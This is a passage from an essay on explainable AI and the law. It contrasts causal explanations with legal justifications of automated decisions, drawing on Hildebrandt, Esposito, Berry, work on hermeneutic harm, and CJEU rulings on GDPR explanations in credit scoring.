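A causal explanation describes what produced a decision, while a legal justification gives the legal grounds that permit it. The two loan models from the 1,000 borrowers show the difference. The income model and the postcode model both give a low-income applicant from the south of the city a 30% chance of repayment. German data protection law allows lenders to use such a score only if it does not come exclusively from address data, so a bank could not use the postcode model even though its score is the same. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether this provision is compatible with EU law.

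Someone has to investigate causes to find out which model produced the 30%, but the law determines whether the bank may rely on it. If the bank used the postcode model, a perfect causal account would prove that it had broken the rule.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives the example of a judge who convicts a defendant of murder and then explains that breakfast was bad and the judge's wife had left. This might truly explain what caused the verdict, but a court of appeal would overturn the conviction because only legally valid reasons can justify it. For Hildebrandt, the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest decisions. A customer who suspects an insurer of discrimination would normally have to prove it, and an explanation of the automated decision may provide the evidence.

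### Deciding what to count

Hildebrandt also argues that software for such decisions depends on interpretation from the start. Hildebrandt takes this argument from the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, who hold that people must decide what something counts as before they can count it. For example, before a researcher can count the cups in a building, someone has to decide whether to include small espresso glasses or cups that people use only for soup, and that depends on why the researcher wants to know.

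"Unable to repay a loan" is harder to define than "cup". A developer might use three missed payments as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. That would put a tenant who withheld rent over a broken boiler in the same category as someone who had run out of money. Developers often choose proxies because the data are cheap and available. The program can then predict missed payments very accurately without anyone asking whether they were the right thing to predict. Hildebrandt argues that companies should explain these choices instead of the mathematics, and give the people affected a say in them.

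This resembles interpretation in Dobson's sense, but it happens before the model exists. It also goes beyond what the CJEU required. A company has to tell customers which of their data it used and how, but neither ruling requires it to defend its definition of a bad borrower.

However, an account of the design choices would not be enough by itself. Dobson never chose "pdf" as a sign of a ballad, and found that the classifier was using it as one only by inspecting the classifier after training.

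### Esposito's case against transparency

In *Transparency versus explanation*, the sociologist Elena Esposito (2021) argues that a good explanation does not have to reveal how a machine works. People explain a decision by saying something new that helps the listener make sense of it and respond to it, without describing their neurons or even most of their thoughts. Esposito borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's definition of explanations as "reformulations with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning that the conversation can continue from them.

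A doctor, a loan applicant and an engineer would each need a different reformulation. Esposito therefore wants software that can answer such people's questions and give them the kind of control that suits their situation. It does not matter to her whether the process behind the answers is intelligible, and she thinks it is hopeless to expect that of deep learning.

After printing had fixed the wording of texts, readers in new situations had to interpret the same words differently. Judges do this with statutes, and lawyers then interpret what the judges wrote. Following Hildebrandt, Esposito regards this freedom of interpretation as the basis of the courts' independence. A legal argument has to convince, but it usually allows more than one reasonable reading, and people who contest a ruling propose a different one.

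She thinks a program that applies legal rules can't offer such an opening, because its argument is a series of formal steps. A lawyer may find an error in one of the steps but can't challenge the program's interpretation, since it never made one. She warns that machines "must explain too much, and too precisely", leaving people nothing to dispute except mistakes.

The CJEU partly agrees with the first half of this analysis. It accepts that a formula is not an explanation and that what the company says has to make sense to the customer, but it also requires the explanation to describe the procedure the company actually applied. In CK's case, "equal weighting" was a reformulation that anyone could understand, but it apparently did not match the assessment that had lost her the contract. Esposito wants explanations to give people control over decisions, and an explanation can't do that if it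 describes a different decision from the one that was made.

The rulings also suggest that Esposito conflates two kinds of ambiguity. OQ won at the CJEU because the word "decision" in the GDPR was open to more than one reading, which is the kind of ambiguity Esposito values. The other kind, SCHUFA's vague account of its scoring, did not help OQ. People need room to argue about what the law means, and they need precise information about what happened to them to make that argument.

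Esposito could fairly reply that a credit score is not a legal argument. Suppose instead that a program refuses someone a benefit for people who live alone, because records show a lodger at the same address, and lists every rule it applied. The claimant can point out that the lodger has left, but may also want to argue that someone with a lodger still lives alone in the sense that matters. The precise record leaves room for this argument and even shows where to make it. The argument fails only if officials treat the interpretation built into the program as the only possible one. Esposito is right to worry about that, but it would result from deference to the machine, not from the precision of its explanation.

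There is also an interpretation to challenge. The program may not have interpreted "alone", but, as Hildebrandt's argument implies, whoever turned the word into a check of the address records did. In 2021 Esposito doubted that machines could produce the ambiguous language of legal argument. Language models can now draft entire verdicts in such language, but they still don't provide a person who is responsible for the interpretation.

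### Berry's demand for understanding

Berry (2023), in *The Explainability Turn*, wants the humanities to have a larger part in the debate about explainable AI. Berry, whom Dobson follows, thinks the debate adopted the natural sciences' idea of explanation as deduction from general laws. He calls this model formal, technical and causal, and doubts that it suits software that pursues goals within social life. He also warns that explaining such software by its purposes, as we do with people, may produce only a familiar-sounding metaphor.

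Like Miller, Berry distinguishes the act of explaining from the explanation it produces, and he reads the GDPR as mostly concerned with the second. He expects companies to look for explanations that protect them legally and are simple enough to show to users. Such explanations may be persuasive rather than transparent.

He proposes adding what he calls "understandability", which draws on the humanities and social sciences. People should be able to ask what history and interests produced a system, and to question the metaphors companies use to describe it. He says little about how to do this for a particular decision, so his proposal is more a direction for research than a method.

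The scientific model also describes the law less accurately than it did in 2023, since an explanation that CK can follow and use against the company is not a deduction from general laws. Berry was unsure whether the GDPR required an account of the whole system or of the individual decision, and the CJEU has since required elements of both. But his warning about persuasive explanations remains sound. Someone who knows exactly which data would have changed a score may still not know why a phone company should judge customers by their age or address, which is the sort of question Berry wants people to ask.

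### When the facts are not enough

*Hidden Risks* (Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) describes hermeneutic harm, which explanations may fail to prevent. The paper defines it as emotional and psychological pain from "a prolonged inability to make sense of an event". According to the psychological research it draws on, people compare what happened with their general expectations of the world. If the two clash, people can revise their view of the event or their expectations, but those who manage neither remain unable to make sense of what happened.

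In one imagined case, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing in front of a self-driving car. The car brakes, but its software calculates that stopping in time would very probably cause a pile-up behind it. The safest option overall is to hit the pedestrian, so the car does, severely injuring them.

Suppose engineers then answer every technical question, including what the sensors recorded, how likely the pile-up was and how the software weighed the injuries. The pedestrian understands the answers and may even accept that the calculation was correct. But people expect that nobody will deliberately run them over on a crossing, and the pedestrian can't call this an accident, because the software weighed the injury against other outcomes and chose it. The pedestrian would instead have to accept that using a crossing means being part of such calculations. Many people would find that impossible, and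 more information about the software would not help.

The example shows that understanding how a decision came about is different from coming to terms with it. It doesn't show how common or severe this harm is. Rebera and colleagues cite evidence from real victims, but it is mostly about missing facts. In one study, relatives of people killed in unsolved homicides were frustrated when the authorities limited what they could learn. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid, told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." Such people need more explanation, at least to begin with.

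Making sense of a decision can also conflict with contesting it. In another imagined case, a bank manager meets with a rejected business owner, explains the reasons, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. The owner may come to terms with the refusal even if she still thinks the criteria are unfair. Rebera and colleagues accept this, and write that the truth of an account is secondary when the aim is to make sense of events. That may be so for someone's peace of mind, but a friendly manager with a plausible story could have talked CK out of a complaint she was right to make.

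Hermeneutic harm is therefore a reason to treat people with respect when explaining decisions to them. It gives less support to Dobson's broad claim that interpretation is still needed after a good explanation, because the car's calculation need not be ambiguous, and the pedestrian is trying to interpret an event in their own life, not the model.

### Checkable reasons, slow readers and opaque judges

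A lawyer might object that courts need reasons someone can check. An expert can rerun a credit model with a higher income to see whether the score changes, but rerunning the model won't show whether missed payments are a fair measure of reliability. If companies could meet their duties with reflections on meaning, they could easily avoid saying what they did.

This is a good reason not to accept interpretation in place of an explanation, but it doesn't justify excluding interpretation. Courts routinely interpret and have other ways of checking the results, such as published reasons, opposing arguments and appeals. The CJEU compared translations of the GDPR to decide what "meaningful information" means. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish place more emphasis on importance. The judges treated these meanings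 as complementary and took them all into account. No measurement could have confirmed that choice, but other lawyers can examine the argument for it.

Interpretation may also be too slow, or depend too much on who does it. A bank can't commission a written interpretation of every refusal. The courts are already slow, since OQ complained to the commissioner in October 2018 and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. One reply is that people can examine the choice of proxies once for each system instead of once for each customer.

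Another option is to save interpretation for the cases that need it. Hildebrandt describes a study in which the anthropologist Anders Munk and colleagues trained a network on 175,000 Facebook comments to predict which emoji people had reacted with. It failed on ambiguous comments, so the researchers used its failures to find the comments worth reading closely. A bank could similarly send the applications its model handles badly to an experienced employee. That would save time, but two employees might still disagree, and applicants have an interest in knowing the criteria beforehand. So it seems better to debate the criteria before a system is in use, and then apply the same ones to every applicant.

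Hildebrandt and Esposito both argue that the law can hold decisions made with software to the same standard as judges' decisions. Judges must give reasons that justify a decision, but they need not report what went on in their heads. Both are responding to the objection that it is unfair to expect more of software than of people, whose reasoning is also opaque. A loan officer, for example, may not know why an applicant seemed unreliable, and may invent a respectable reason afterwards.

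That answer works against people who want to see inside every machine simply because it is a machine. We still need to know what caused a decision, because a respectable reason can hide discrimination by a person or a program. The objection overlooks an advantage of software here. If the company provides access, an investigator can resubmit the same application with a different address and see whether the decision changes. A loan officer can't judge the same applicant afresh, so there are good grounds for expecting more from the program.
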